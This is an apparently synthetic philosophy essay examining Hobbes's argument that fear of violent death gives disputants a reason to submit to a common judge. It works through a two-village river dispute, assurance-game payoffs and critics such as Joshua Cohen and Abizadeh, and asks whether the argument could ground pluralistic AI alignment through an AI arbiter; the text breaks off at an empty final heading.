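# Hobbes's argument from peace, and whether it could justify accepting an AI arbiter's judgment

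## The question and the terms it needs

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English philosopher who wrote *Leviathan* (1651), argued that peace gives people who disagree about justice a reason to let a common judge settle their disputes. He thought that without such a judge, disagreement ends in violence, and that almost anyone would rather lose a case than die fighting over it. Philosophers still dispute whether this reasoning works without some shared moral belief. The same issue now comes up in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Some authors in that field hope that people who cannot agree on values might agree on a procedure.

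Suppose two farming villages share a river. The people upstream hold that water belongs to whoever first dug the channels. The people downstream hold that it belongs to whoever needs it most, and each village regards the other's principle as an excuse for theft. A traveller offers to rule on the dispute. Any reason she offers for accepting her ruling must persuade both villages, given what each already believes. She cannot appeal to justice, because at least one village rejects any principle she might cite. She also cannot claim to be wiser about water rights, because the villagers would ask by whose standard.

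Hobbes had a larger quarrel in mind, the English Civil War (1642–1651), in which King and Parliament fought over who held final authority in the kingdom. Disputes about church government and worship continued throughout the war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to believe that the burdens of even the most oppressive government are slight compared with the miseries of civil war. He wanted a state that would not collapse from within. In the introduction to *Leviathan* (Jonathan Bennett's modernised text, 2004), he compares the state to an artificial man, with sedition as its sickness and civil war as its death.

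### The argument in five steps

*Private judgment* is each person's own decision about what is right, what people owe one another and what safety requires, when she acts on that decision without a common judge. In chapter 7, Hobbes describes judgment in courtroom language, as the last opinion a person reaches in an inquiry, her "resolute and final sentence" (*The English Works, vol. III (Leviathan)*, Online Library of Liberty). He says that "conscience" first meant knowledge of a fact that two or more people share. He complains that people in love with their own new opinions later gave those opinions the same revered name, and so claimed to know what they only thought. The villagers on the river are in this position, because each side believes that it knows who owns the water, though they may also be greedy.

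The *state of nature* is Hobbes's name for the condition of people, or states, with no common power over them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lacks both an agency with recognised authority to arbitrate disputes and effective power to enforce that agency's decisions. Hobbes gave three examples: sovereigns in their relations with one another, some peoples, such as those in parts of America, who he believed still lived this way, and any society whose government breaks down in civil war. Civil war matters most to him, so his argument does not depend on whether humanity ever lived this way in the remote past.

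With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Where people act on private judgment, they come into conflict.
2. Conflict that nobody has the authority to end exposes everyone to violent death.
3. People want above all to avoid violent death.
4. Only a common judge, whose rulings replace private judgment on the disputed questions, can end the conflict.
5. So each person has a reason to submit to such a judge, provided that the others submit too.

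Step 1 can hold even if nobody is wicked, as long as each person decides what she needs, what others owe her and what piety demands, decides the same questions for everybody else, and enforces her answers where she can. Step 3 is stronger than it may look, because "above all" goes beyond the assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hobbes, which is that people "generally" shun death and that most of them have a very strong desire to stay alive. It matters a good deal whether ranking survival "above all" is itself a value.

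Step 5 also depends on a premise missing from the list, that people should take the means they believe are necessary to their most important ends. Hobbes assumes this as a principle of practical rationality. Without it, steps 1 to 4 describe a predicament but don't imply that anyone should do anything about it.

The proviso in step 5 comes from what Hobbes calls the *laws of nature*, which are rules of reason for reaching and keeping peace. They direct people to seek peace with others who are willing, give up part of their freedom on mutual terms, keep their agreements, and judge impartially. Hobbes thinks a rational person always assents to these rules but need act on them only when she can do so safely, because a village that laid down its weapons alone, for example, would be easier to rob.

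The bargain is a *covenant*, Hobbes's word for an agreement in which at least one party must trust another to perform later. For example, if the upstream village opens its sluices in spring in return for labour at harvest, it bears the risk all summer. In the political covenant, people promise one another that they will all obey the same authority.

The five steps don't settle who owns the water. Each village judges by its own standards whether it would rather fight or live under rulings that it will sometimes think wrong. The argument succeeds if each village prefers the rulings, even if their reasons differ and they agree about nothing else.

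### The presupposition charge

Many philosophers would doubt this. The *presupposition charge* is the claim that every procedure for settling disputes, however neutral it looks, relies on substantive values. If the charge is right, the traveller is already relying on a view of justice, whether or not she knows it.

Joshua Cohen gives a careful philosophical statement of it in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994). Stuart Hampshire had held that people with conflicting moralities will never agree on which outcomes are just but can agree on fair ways of reaching decisions. Cohen replies that procedural and substantive values come "as parts of a package". In his best example, everyone in a religiously divided society accepts democratic procedure, with full voting rights and free political speech. A majority then passes a constitutional amendment that makes Sunday worship compulsory. Opponents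 can still vote and campaign for repeal, so the procedure is intact. But people who believe God obliges them to worship on another day could hardly have consented to a process that might realistically have this result.

A defender of pure procedure can redesign the process, perhaps by requiring a supermajority on religious questions. Cohen argues that anyone who calls the new process fairer *because* it protects worship has already agreed on something substantive, namely that freedom of worship matters.

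Cohen makes the same point about the demand for a fair hearing. Hampshire thought it unreasonable to insist on winning but reasonable to insist on a hearing. Cohen argues that a hearing matters because people have an interest in voicing their convictions and in being publicly recognized as equals, and that both interests extend well beyond procedure, to religious liberty and the distribution of resources.

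Cohen concludes only that if people with different moralities can agree on fair procedures, they can also agree on substantive justice. He is not a sceptic, but he points out that a nihilist can accept the same link between procedure and substance and infer that agreement on either is hopeless. The nihilist's version should worry the two villages, because they have no agreement of any kind to start from.

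It also ought to worry some people who work on AI. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains why procedures are attractive. As more people's values count, the preferences they all share dwindle towards nothing, and the values that survive, such as justice or welfare, are too general to direct a system. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a talk at Oxford, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind therefore proposed that an AI system should align with principles that fair processes produce. He developed the idea with his co-author, Geoffrey Keeling. They regard the usual alternatives, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, as incomplete and as resting on the wrong kind of justification.

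But somebody has to decide what makes a process fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, starts from Gabriel's approach and asks how a procedure should treat people whose claims differ in strength. Drawing on the philosopher John Broome, it argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that this supports building some randomness into algorithmic decisions. Someone who thinks the strongest claim should simply win will reject that procedure. Their disagreement is also a dispute about values, this time over the procedure that was supposed to settle the original dispute.

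Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a similar complaint about assistance games, a design in which an AI system estimates a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) by interacting with her. The engineers choose no values, but they assume that human values have the form of a utility function, which he calls "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". This objection relies on Isaiah Berlin's influential but contested view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri objects mainly to specifications that stop updating, so his argument leaves room for procedures that people keep revising.

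*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* raises different objections to fair-process proposals: the system may pursue a poor proxy for what people agreed on, outsiders may be unable to check it, and powerful actors may dominate the process. These are faults in how a procedure runs, whereas the presupposition charge would apply even to a procedure that ran perfectly.

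Cohen's target is a consensus that some process is *fair*, but a Hobbesian villager need not think the traveller's process fair, only better than war. Cohen observes that if bargaining from a Hobbesian state of nature counted as a fair procedure, then a fair procedure could produce even slavery, given the right preferences. Rosenfeld (1998), in *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism*, turns this kind of worry into a dilemma for social-contract theories, with Hobbes and John Rawls as his cases: such a theory is either purely procedural and not just, or just and only derivatively procedural. A defender of Hobbes can answer that his argument was meant to secure peace, not justice. This seems the right answer, but accepting all five steps only gives the villagers a reason to want *some* judge. They may still fight over whether to choose the traveller or the downstream priest, and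 values can easily come back in with that choice.

### Three senses of "non-moral ground"

Whether Hobbes escapes the charge depends on what it means to call peace a non-moral ground for accepting a judge. The phrase "non-moral ground" has three senses, and people arguing about Hobbes often switch between them.

In the *agreement sense*, a ground is non-moral if it needs no agreement on justice. This asks for less than one might expect. Hampshire, as Cohen reports him, rests fair procedure on great evils that very different moralities recognise, among them murder, starvation and torture, and he treats the duty to support such procedures as absolute. That is plainly a moral position. It still passes in the agreement sense, or nearly so, because people can hold it while disagreeing about what a just society looks like. (Hampshire concedes that some extreme forms of religious fundamentalism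 cannot support it.)

The *prudential sense* is stricter because it allows no moral premises, only prudential reasons, which rest on the agent's own interests and not on what she owes to others. It is unclear from Hobbes's text whether he meets this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that commentators disagree about whether his laws of nature are precepts of prudence, divine commands or moral imperatives of some other kind. He also makes a normative assumption when he gives everyone in the state of nature a right to do whatever she sincerely judges necessary to preserve herself. The five steps above do not mention this right, so a reader who wants a purely prudential version of the argument can try to leave it out and keep the appeal to fear.

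The *value-free sense* is the strictest. In this sense, the argument uses no evaluative premise, meaning no claim that anything is good, bad or worth pursuing. The obstacle is David Hume's observation, on which Spizzirri also relies, that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen. Step 5 is a conclusion about what people have reason to do. If "reason" there means that they *ought* to submit, the argument has used an evaluative premise somewhere, most likely the principle that people should take the means to their ends. The argument stays value-free if step 5 is read as the factual claim that submission would get people what they most want. But then the villager has only a piece of information that she may use or ignore, and it doesn't follow that she ought to submit.

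An argument can therefore pass in one sense and fail in another. Hampshire's passes in the agreement sense but fails in the prudential sense. A Hobbesian argument from self-interest might pass in both and still fail in the value-free sense. That last failure is a serious problem only if one party does not share the value the argument relies on. If both villages already want to stay alive more than they want the water, neither has grounds to refuse the traveller just because this preference is a value.

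### Arbitrator and sovereign

The traveller is an *arbitrator*, a judge whom the parties to a dispute accept by agreement and who need not have the power to enforce the decision. A *sovereign* is a person or assembly that people authorise to judge all their disputes and that has the power to enforce its rulings. *Arbiter* covers both. An *AI arbiter* is an AI system whose rulings the parties treat as final. It could in principle be an arbitrator or a sovereign, but a program that two companies consult about a contract is very different from one that commands the police.

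Hobbes wanted a sovereign with the powers to make law, judge cases, enforce judgments, raise taxes and wage war. He held that these powers depend on one another, so a ruler who loses one may lose the use of the others. People can set up a sovereign by covenanting with one another, or they can promise obedience to a conqueror in exchange for their lives. People act out of fear in both cases, and Hobbes thought both equally legitimate.

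Step 4 is much easier to defend for a sovereign than for an arbitrator. Suppose the traveller decides in favour of the downstream village. The upstream village still has its channels and its weapons, and no extra water flows until its people choose to open the sluices. They may well do so if they expect to need her again, or if the award is a *modus vivendi*, a settlement each side keeps because it serves its interests under the present balance of power. A sovereign could send soldiers to open the sluices. The downstream village would then not have to trust its neighbours, but both villages would face a power that neither could resist.

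## Why private judgment leads to violence

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defends step 1, the claim that people who act on private judgment come into conflict. He begins by arguing that although some people are physically stronger than others, the weakest can still kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. (Joint plots need some trust among the plotters, so Hobbes can't mean that nobody in the state of nature ever cooperates.) The equality he describes is one of vulnerability, not moral worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumes that nobody is invulnerable and nobody can expect to dominate the rest.

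Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind than in strength. He says prudence is only experience, and equal time gives equal experience to people who apply themselves equally to the same things. As further evidence, he jokes that almost everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution. The joke also hints at trouble, since people who think themselves wiser than nearly all their neighbours will not readily defer to them.

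People who are equal in ability have equal hope of getting what they want. If two of them want something they cannot both have, each has enough chance of winning to try for it, and they become enemies.

### Competition, distrust and glory

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition leads people to attack for gain, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") for safety, and glory for reputation.

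Competition does not require a general shortage. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes’s Leviathan*, points out that Hobbes defines power as a person's present means to some future good, and that these means are enough only if they exceed those of rivals. The upstream village may have plenty of water this year, but if its neighbours double their fields and their fighting men, it becomes less able to keep that water. The village then needs more power, even if its people take no pleasure in having it.

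Hobbes's argument in the chapter depends mostly on distrust. If someone plants and builds, he says, others will probably join forces to take the crop, and perhaps the owner's life or liberty too. The invaders then face the same danger from the next group. Keeping watch is a poor defence against plots, so the most reasonable way to be safe is what he calls anticipation: mastering other people by force or trickery before they become a threat. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be glad to live "within modest bounds", but Hobbes thinks they could not survive for long by defence alone.

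As for glory, everyone wants others to value him as highly as he values himself. Without a common power to restrain him, he will injure people who show contempt, to force them to value him more and to set an example for onlookers. Piirimäe argues that this concern is mostly rational, because a reputation for power is a form of power, and a village that lets insults pass looks like an easy target. He distinguishes this defensive pride, which Hobbes attributes to everyone, from the vainglory of the minority who risk their lives for conquest.

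Hobbes considers people to be at war for as long as they know that others are disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even when no one is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which consists in a tendency to rain over many days rather than in one or two showers. This insecurity is enough to stop people farming, building or trading, since they cannot count on keeping the results, and their lives become "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes replied to readers who found this too gloomy that they lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own servants, even though they have laws and armed officers to protect them.

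The right of self-preservation, which Hobbes calls the right of nature, makes matters worse. Almost anything might seem necessary to somebody's survival, so in practice this right becomes a right "to all things". If the downstream village decides that it will never be safe while its neighbours control the sluices, it has a right to seize the sluices, and the upstream village has an equal right to keep them. But the right only removes an objection to striking first. The motive is fear, which people would have without the right.

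### "Good", "evil" and right reason

On the argument so far, the villages could agree completely about justice and still fight. Hobbes explains what is wrong with private *judgment* earlier in the book, in chapter 6, *Of the Interiour Beginnings of Voluntary Motions Commonly Called the Passions*. He says that people call whatever they desire good and whatever they hate evil. In his view, nothing is good or evil "simply and absolutely", and nobody can find a common rule by inspecting the things themselves. The rule comes from each person where there is no state, and from the sovereign where there is one. It can also come from an arbitrator whom people who disagree appoint by consent, and whose decision they make the rule.

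A reader can reject this theory of what "good" means and still accept the argument. Even if there is a true answer about who owns the water, two villages that cannot agree on it are no better off than if there were none, because each will still act on its own opinion.

Chapter 5, *Of Reason, and Science*, applies the same thought to reasoning. Hobbes treats reasoning as a kind of calculation. Even professors of arithmetic make mistakes, he notes, and a sum does not become correct because many people approve it. So when two people dispute an account, they must agree to treat some arbitrator's reason as right reason, or they will either come to blows or leave the dispute undecided. Hobbes adds that people who loudly demand that right reason should judge usually mean their own reason. He compares them to a card player who, after the trump suit has been fixed, wants to use the suit he holds most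 of as trumps.

Hobbes passes quickly over the possibility that a dispute may remain undecided, but it limits his claim. Private judgment threatens violence only on questions where people have to act and their actions conflict. The villages can leave open for centuries which of them has the better principle, but in a dry July the water will go somewhere whether or not they agree.

Better reasoning would not remove the danger. David Gauthier, a philosopher who reconstructs Hobbes's argument as a theory of rational choice, argues that even infallible people would come into conflict. In a severe drought, for example, each of two villages might correctly conclude that it needs the whole river to survive. They would be in conflict even though neither had made a mistake that the other could correct.

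### Greed or fear

Commentators disagree about what turns these quarrels into war, and a common judge would have a different job to do on each account.

John Rawls and Gauthier describe the state of nature as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual war. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that this makes everyone a would-be conqueror, whereas Hobbes says many people would happily live in peace. It also makes fear irrelevant, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma attacks even if she is certain the other is harmless.

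In Gregory Kavka's version, the players meet repeatedly, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations. But if they know which meeting is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the meeting before, and so on back to the first. If no meeting is known to be the last, cooperation can be rational, but then it is unclear why anyone needs an absolute sovereign. Jean Hampton answers that some players are too short-sighted to see that they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn reply that Hobbes never makes war depend on such short-sightedness.

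Michael Moehler emphasizes fear. He argues in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) that people in the state of nature lack assurance about one another. In an *assurance game*, each player would rather live in peace than attack a peaceful neighbour, but would rather attack than wait for a neighbour who is about to attack. *Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (2002) combines the two games, with people who want to dominate playing as if in a prisoner's dilemma and moderate people playing as if in an assurance game. The combined model fits the text better because Hobbes describes both types of people.

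We can test the fear explanation with numbers. Suppose each village must decide tonight whether to hold back or attack, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one village's payoffs, where higher is better. The other village's payoffs are the same.

| | The other village holds back | The other village attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the village's estimate of the chance that its neighbour will hold back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and attacking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore at least as good as attacking if 3*p* is at least *p* + 1, which means that *p* must be at least 1/2. So a village does better by holding back if it thinks its neighbour will probably do the same.

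Now suppose that a village caught unprepared faces death, and put that outcome at −7 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 7, which is better than attacking only if *p* is above 8/9. A village that is 80 per cent sure its neighbour will hold back will now attack, although it would much prefer peace. If the neighbour reasons in the same way, both will attack, and each will think the other's attack confirmed its suspicion.

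Fear of death therefore drives people to strike first as well as to submit. The incentive to strike first depends on how much worse it is to be attacked unprepared than to be attacked while also attacking. That difference is 1 point in the first version and 8 in the second. If open war were as deadly as a surprise attack, the difference would disappear, and even a terrified village would gain nothing by striking first.

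A single aggressor can spread this fear widely. Suppose ten households meet in random pairs, with death at −7, and one of them always attacks. Eight of the nine others that each peaceable household might meet are peaceable, so *p* is exactly 8/9, just enough to keep the peace. Now suppose one peaceable household is slightly more afraid and puts death at −9. It needs *p* to be at least 10/11, so it attacks. Once the remaining eight expect this, each can count on only seven of the nine others being peaceable, so they attack too. Schaefer and Sohn build a more general model of how peace breaks down in this way, in which people care how their holdings compare with others' and are unsure how much others care. They set out to show that war would follow even without aggressors.

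Schaefer and Sohn also identify a weakness in Moehler's account. If each village expects the other to hold back, neither gains by attacking, so peace is as stable as war. The villagers could also talk, signal their intentions or take turns to act, though Hobbes could answer that an aggressor would send the same friendly messages. Schaefer and Sohn conclude that the assurance game gives no reason to think war is inevitable. They are right, and step 1 is safer as the claim that people who act on private judgment are always at risk of war, which a small shock can start. The later steps need only this claim, because the risk of war is itself a reason to want a judge.

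A trusted common judge works by raising *p*. If the traveller's ruling makes each village 95 per cent confident that the other will hold back, then holding back is worth 2.5, even if death is worth −7. Attacking is worth 1.95, and open war only 1. The traveller needs no soldiers, and neither village has to believe that she is right about the water. But she has to make each village very confident that the other will hold back, and the more the villagers fear death, the more confident they have to be.

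If the 2 in the table were a 4, conquering a peaceful neighbour would be better than peace, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking would then be the better choice even if each side were certain the other would stay peaceful (*p* = 1). To deter attacks, a sovereign would have to penalise attackers by more than 1 point.

Neither version requires the villages to share a view of justice. In the assurance game, each must rank peace first and suffering a surprise attack last, but one may do so because it fears for its children and the other because it fears for its shrine.

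### Disagreement as contempt

The payoffs contain no opinions about right and wrong, which is odd for an argument against private judgment. In *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, Abizadeh (2011) argues that the primary source of Hobbesian war is disagreement, rather than scarcity, natural selfishness or a ruthless concern for survival. People read disagreement as a sign of contempt, and they are fragile and prickly enough for a trivial slight to enrage them. In *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes’s Disagreement Theory of War*, Abizadeh (2020) finds this thesis throughout Hobbes's career, but argues that in *Leviathan* Hobbes abandons an earlier argument that blamed war primarily on vainglorious people who want to dominate.

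Chapter 13 gives good evidence for this. Hobbes lists "a different opinion" among the trifles that people fight over, next to a word and a smile. It also fits what he says there about wisdom. If I think myself wiser than nearly everyone, a neighbour who contradicts me values me less than I value myself. Still, "primary" seems too strong for this chapter alone. Hobbes derives war from distrust before he mentions insults, and two people who want the same field can become enemies without disagreeing about anything.

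The fear explanation and the disagreement theory explain violence better together. In the game, *p* is each village's private judgment of how dangerous the other is, and disagreement gives each village reason to think the other is more dangerous. When the downstream people call the upstream title a sham, the upstream people learn that their neighbours feel entitled to the water. If they also take the remark as an insult, they may come to prefer revenge to peace. The payoff of 2 in the table then rises above 3, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

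On Abizadeh's account, the judge is a sovereign whose main function is to settle the meaning of the most controversial words in social life. The sovereign must also reduce public disagreement, neutralise glory, magnify the fear of death and root out subversive doctrines. The traveller did none of this, so after she has ruled on the sluices, each village can still call the other a nest of thieves. If a sovereign has to *magnify* the fear of death, people presumably do not always fear it enough to keep the peace, which is a problem for step 3.

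### Mutual vulnerability

The first-strike mechanism requires a dispute that people cannot leave undecided, real doubt about what the other side will do, and some advantage in acting first. There must also be no trusted power already protecting both sides. Above all, each side must be able to kill the other. They need not be equally strong, since even a weak neighbour can kill by poisoning a well.

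Suppose nobody can breach the upstream village's walls. A surprise attack does it no more damage than an expected one, so it never has to strike out of fear. It also has little to gain from a judge. If it can take the whole river without risk, the fear of violent death gives it no reason to accept the traveller's ruling. An AI system that nobody could harm would be in the same position. The downstream village has good reason to want a judge, but it may have to surrender instead.

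Piirimäe thinks defensive pride keeps more equal neighbours from surrendering to one another. Gabriella Slomp, whose reading Piirimäe discusses, thinks that people in the state of nature would rather submit to an attacker than fight a war. If everyone knew who would yield, the result would be a hierarchy, not a war of all against all. Piirimäe argues that no such hierarchy forms because most people won't let their neighbours despise them, even though they don't want to rule them. Would-be conquerors therefore keep meeting resistance.

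Vulnerability also comes in degrees. Hobbes compares kings to gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, and calls this a posture of war. Yet he admits that it does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because kings protect their subjects' industry. By his account, then, rulers have a weaker reason than private people to submit to a common judge. The two villages fall in between. Unlike a lone farmer, they can post guards in shifts, but a single night raid could still burn the winter's grain.

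## Whether fear of violent death is itself a value

The danger of a night raid gives the two villages a reason to want a judge only if they would rather lose the case than die. Step 3 of Hobbes's argument says that they would, because people want above all to avoid violent death. Readers can take this premise in four ways:

- *A psychological law:* everyone, by nature, avoids death more than anything else.
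- *A generalisation:* most people do so, most of the time.
- *A judgment:* death is the worst thing that can happen to a person, so everyone ought to fear it most.
- *A conditional:* anyone who does want above all to stay alive has a reason to submit.

Only the judgment asserts a value outright. But Hobbes also needs a true premise, and he would like it to give everyone a reason to submit.

### The falling stone

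The psychological law has textual support in *De Cive*, Hobbes's earlier treatise on politics, where he wrote that everyone shuns death, "the chiefest of naturall evills", by an impulse as natural as the one that moves a stone downward.

Gorham, in *Hobbes and evil*, explains this through Hobbes's physiology, in which pain is a lessening of the vital motion in the heart and pleasure an increase in it. Death stops that motion for good, so it must be the most painful event of all. It also ends a person's power to get anything else she wants. Hobbes even said we should presume that a man who kills himself is of unsound mind.

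If this were a true law, step 3 would not need a value, just as a prediction about stones doesn't. But two chapters later, when Hobbes explains why the laws of nature forbid people to show contempt for one another, he says that "most men would rather lose their lives" than suffer an insult. By his account, then, most men do not shun death above all.

A defender can weaken the comparison. A stone moves downward unless something holds it up, and the fear of death may likewise give way to something stronger. This is enough for Hobbes, because he concludes only that nobody deserves blame for protecting her own body. That excuse requires the fear to be strong and natural, but people need not always yield to it. In chapter 2 he says that people who reach "a certain high degree of feare" cannot help resisting an attacker. He also mentions people who are "not stout enough" to bear wounds or death,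 which implies that others are.

The introduction to *Leviathan* makes the law even harder to defend. Hobbes says there that everyone has the same passions, but that what people desire or fear varies with their character and upbringing. So some people may fear disgrace more than death.

### Honour and damnation

The philosopher Sharon Lloyd, interviewed by Marshall in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, argues that Hobbes traced disorder to *transcendent interests*, her term for interests that a person will sacrifice her life for if she has to. Religious martyrs and revolutionaries may have them, but so may parents protecting their children, volunteers for military service and proud people protecting their reputations. Lloyd thinks people naturally want to avoid violent death, but the fears of dishonour and damnation that they learn from their culture routinely override this desire. She thus disagrees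 with the standard picture of Hobbes, in which people care most, or only, about survival, so a government need only threaten them with death.

One of her examples is a story Hobbes tells about young women who were hanging themselves out of a romantic notion. The village elders decreed that they would strip and display the body of any maiden who killed herself, and the suicides stopped. A threat of execution would have been useless, but the decree worked because, as Hobbes remarks, the women cared more for their honour than for their lives.

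Hobbes worried more about damnation. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, he says that ambitious sect leaders taught ordinary people mistaken ideas about what salvation required, and so led them to rebel. Lloyd adds that Hobbes did not think it irrational to care about one's eternal prospects.

The payoffs from the river dispute show why threats fail here. Peace is worth 3 and death −7, as before. Suppose a villager values damnation at −1,000 and thinks there is a 1% chance that obeying the judge will damn her. Obedience is then worth 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −7.03, which is slightly worse than certain execution, assuming she expects no punishment in the next life for rebelling. If she thinks damnation is infinitely bad, even the slightest chance that obeying will damn her outweighs any earthly penalty.

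Ahrensdorf (2000), in *The Fear of Death and the Longing for Immortality*, argues that the difficulty is permanent. He compares Hobbes with Thucydides, the Greek historian whom Hobbes translated. Hobbes believed that fear could restrain people's hopes, so that a properly ordered state need never collapse into civil war. Thucydides, as Ahrensdorf reads him, believed that anarchy keeps coming back because people's hope of living on after death is stronger than even their fear of a violent end.

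Ahrensdorf begins with modern cases, including religious movements in the Islamic world, India and Israel, and ethnic hatreds in the former Yugoslavia. These cases show that states can lose authority over people, but they are weaker evidence about hopes of immortality, because someone may kill for her nation without expecting to survive death in any form.

He also finds a difficulty that does not depend on religion. Hobbes observed that people strive for honour most when they are least troubled about necessities. On this account, people who are safe forget how vulnerable they are and grow vain, and their vanity leads back to war. If the traveller's rulings kept the peace on the river for forty years, the villages would raise children who had never feared a raid, and who would feel less of the fear that made their parents accept her.

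### Most people, most of the time

The generalisation allows for all these exceptions. David Boonin-Vail reads Hobbes's ethics as assuming that "most people, most of the time" rank their own deaths as the greatest possible evil. That may well be true, and it is not a value judgment. Andrew Cohen quotes this reading in *Warmongers, Martyrs, and Madmen versus the Hobbesian Laws of Nature* (2002) and complains that Boonin-Vail does not explain why we may disregard the people who care less about survival.

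The complaint is part of a wider problem. Hobbes claims that everyone agrees on the value of peace and of the laws of nature, which he calls conclusions of right reason. But he also holds that in the state of nature each person may decide which reasons govern her own conduct, so a martyr or a warmonger may decide against peace. Andrew Cohen says that Hobbes must explain either why people's reasoning would still converge or why the exceptions do not matter.

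A few exceptions can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of ten households, when one household always attacked, the others were still just confident enough to hold back. If a second did the same, all the rest would attack, even though eight of the ten want peace.

A sovereign can reduce this danger by locking up the people it cannot persuade. Hobbes notes that officers bring criminals to punishment in fetters or under guard, and takes this as a sign that the criminals' promises do not bind them well enough. But the guards must also obey. Lloyd quotes Hobbes's reply to anyone who would rely on an army to enforce the law: "But what shall force the army?"

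Locking up a martyr also gives her no reason to submit. Gregory Kavka accepted a similar gap in a related argument about why people should be moral. He held that a moral life is in the interest of the vast majority, but admitted that the argument may fail for "clever psychopaths". Martyrs are harder to set aside because they may be acting on the very convictions that the judge has to rule on, in which case Hobbes's argument gives one side of the dispute no reason to submit.

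### What people ought to fear

If Hobbes wants a reason that reaches everyone, he can say that avoiding death *ought* to come first, whatever people happen to think. Strauss (1963) defended a reading of this kind in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes*, arguing that Hobbes drew his ideas from his own experience of human nature and not from science or tradition. On this reading, Hobbes's politics rests on a moral attitude that his later talk of motion and geometry obscures. Strauss took Hobbes to regard fear of violent death as fundamentally just and vanity as fundamentally unjust, and to think that the state exists above all to control vanity.

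If Strauss is right, Hobbes's argument starts from a value judgment. A proud man who would rather die than yield would have to accept that his pride is a vice before he could accept the argument.

*De Cive* gives Strauss some support. Hobbes says there that everyone in the state of nature is willing to hurt others, but that some are more to blame for it. A temperate man fights to defend himself, while a man of "fiery spirit" fights because he thinks himself superior. Gorham points out that Hobbes takes a harsher position in *Leviathan*, where he says right and wrong have no place in a state of war. Strauss could answer that the original moral view still underlies this position. But Hobbes left no systematic account of his politics from before 1640, so there is little evidence that he originally held a view independent of his science.

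Gorham himself attributes an objective good to Hobbes without relying on Strauss's history. On his reading, self-preservation is good for everyone, independently of "person, place and time". Hobbes distinguishes real goods from apparent ones, so he can say that poison is bad even for someone who wants to drink it. He thinks that passion has usually distorted people's reasoning when they choose war.

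Hobbes accuses anyone who prefers the state of nature of self-contradiction, because everyone desires what is good for him and nobody thinks a war of all against all is good for him. Warmongers are a possible counterexample. Andrew Cohen cites a song by Schumann in which a hussar, a light cavalryman, tells his sword that "tedious peace" has lasted too long. Hobbes could fairly reply that the hussar presumably wants to fight alongside a regiment and drink wine when he comes home, and that a war of all against all would offer him neither.

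This answer doesn't work against an avenger who would gladly die if his enemy died too. Hobbes says that revenge which looks only to the past has no aim, so it comes from vainglory and is without reason. But the avenger does have an aim, which is to see his enemy suffer.

Jean Hampton argues that this kind of glory-seeking defeats itself, because violence is an ineffective and dishonest way to raise one's worth relative to others. Andrew Cohen thinks she is correct as long as people do not want glory for its own sake. He is not convinced that the desire for glory is irrational in itself, and his doubt seems right on Hobbes's own account of value. If good depends on what each person desires, a martyr is not mistaken about value when she puts salvation above her life. Hobbes can correct her only about facts, such as whether dying will save her soul.

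The judgment would give everyone a reason to submit, but only by ranking survival above honour and salvation. This ranking isn't a claim about justice, so the argument technically still passes in the agreement sense. But the argument is little help in the river case if the downstream villagers think the water is sacred and worth dying for.

### A reason only for those who want to live

The conditional requires no such ranking, and some of Hobbes's own words support it. He admits that the laws of nature are conclusions, or theorems, about what tends to keep people alive, and are not properly laws. According to Andrew Cohen, Stephen Darwall regards them as empty instrumental truths until we apply them to people with an "inescapable" desire for self-preservation. Robert Shaver similarly says that Hobbes need not explain why peace is good, provided that his reader finds it good.

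On this reading each villager supplies the value herself, so the villages do not have to agree that survival is what people *should* want.

Arthur Ripstein doubts that the argument can justify as much as Hobbes hoped. He says that a Hobbesian contract can justify institutions only because it incorporates conditions that people already accept. If they accept other considerations too, they have no special reason to choose from the standpoint of the state of nature. A villager might fear death and also feel bound to her ancestors, who dug the channels. She can use the conditional to work out how to act on her fear, but it gives her no reason to let fear decide the question unless survival is what she wants above all.

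Hobbes can widen the condition, however, because he lists other passions that incline people to peace, as Ahrensdorf notes. These include the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one by work. A mother who would die for her children does not want above all to avoid her own death, but she has an excellent reason to want a judge, because the next raid may kill them. So, as in the assurance game, the villagers don't have to value the same thing most, as long as war threatens whatever each values most.

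Lloyd attributes an argument of this form to Hobbes. She says he tried to give each person a reason to obey that they could regard as sufficient, starting from their own beliefs and interests. One person obeys for salvation and another to bring up her children safely. This seems to be the best version of step 3. It leaves out only those whose deepest commitments require them to fight or forbid them to obey, but they are the people most likely to start a civil war.

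### Scripture and schooling

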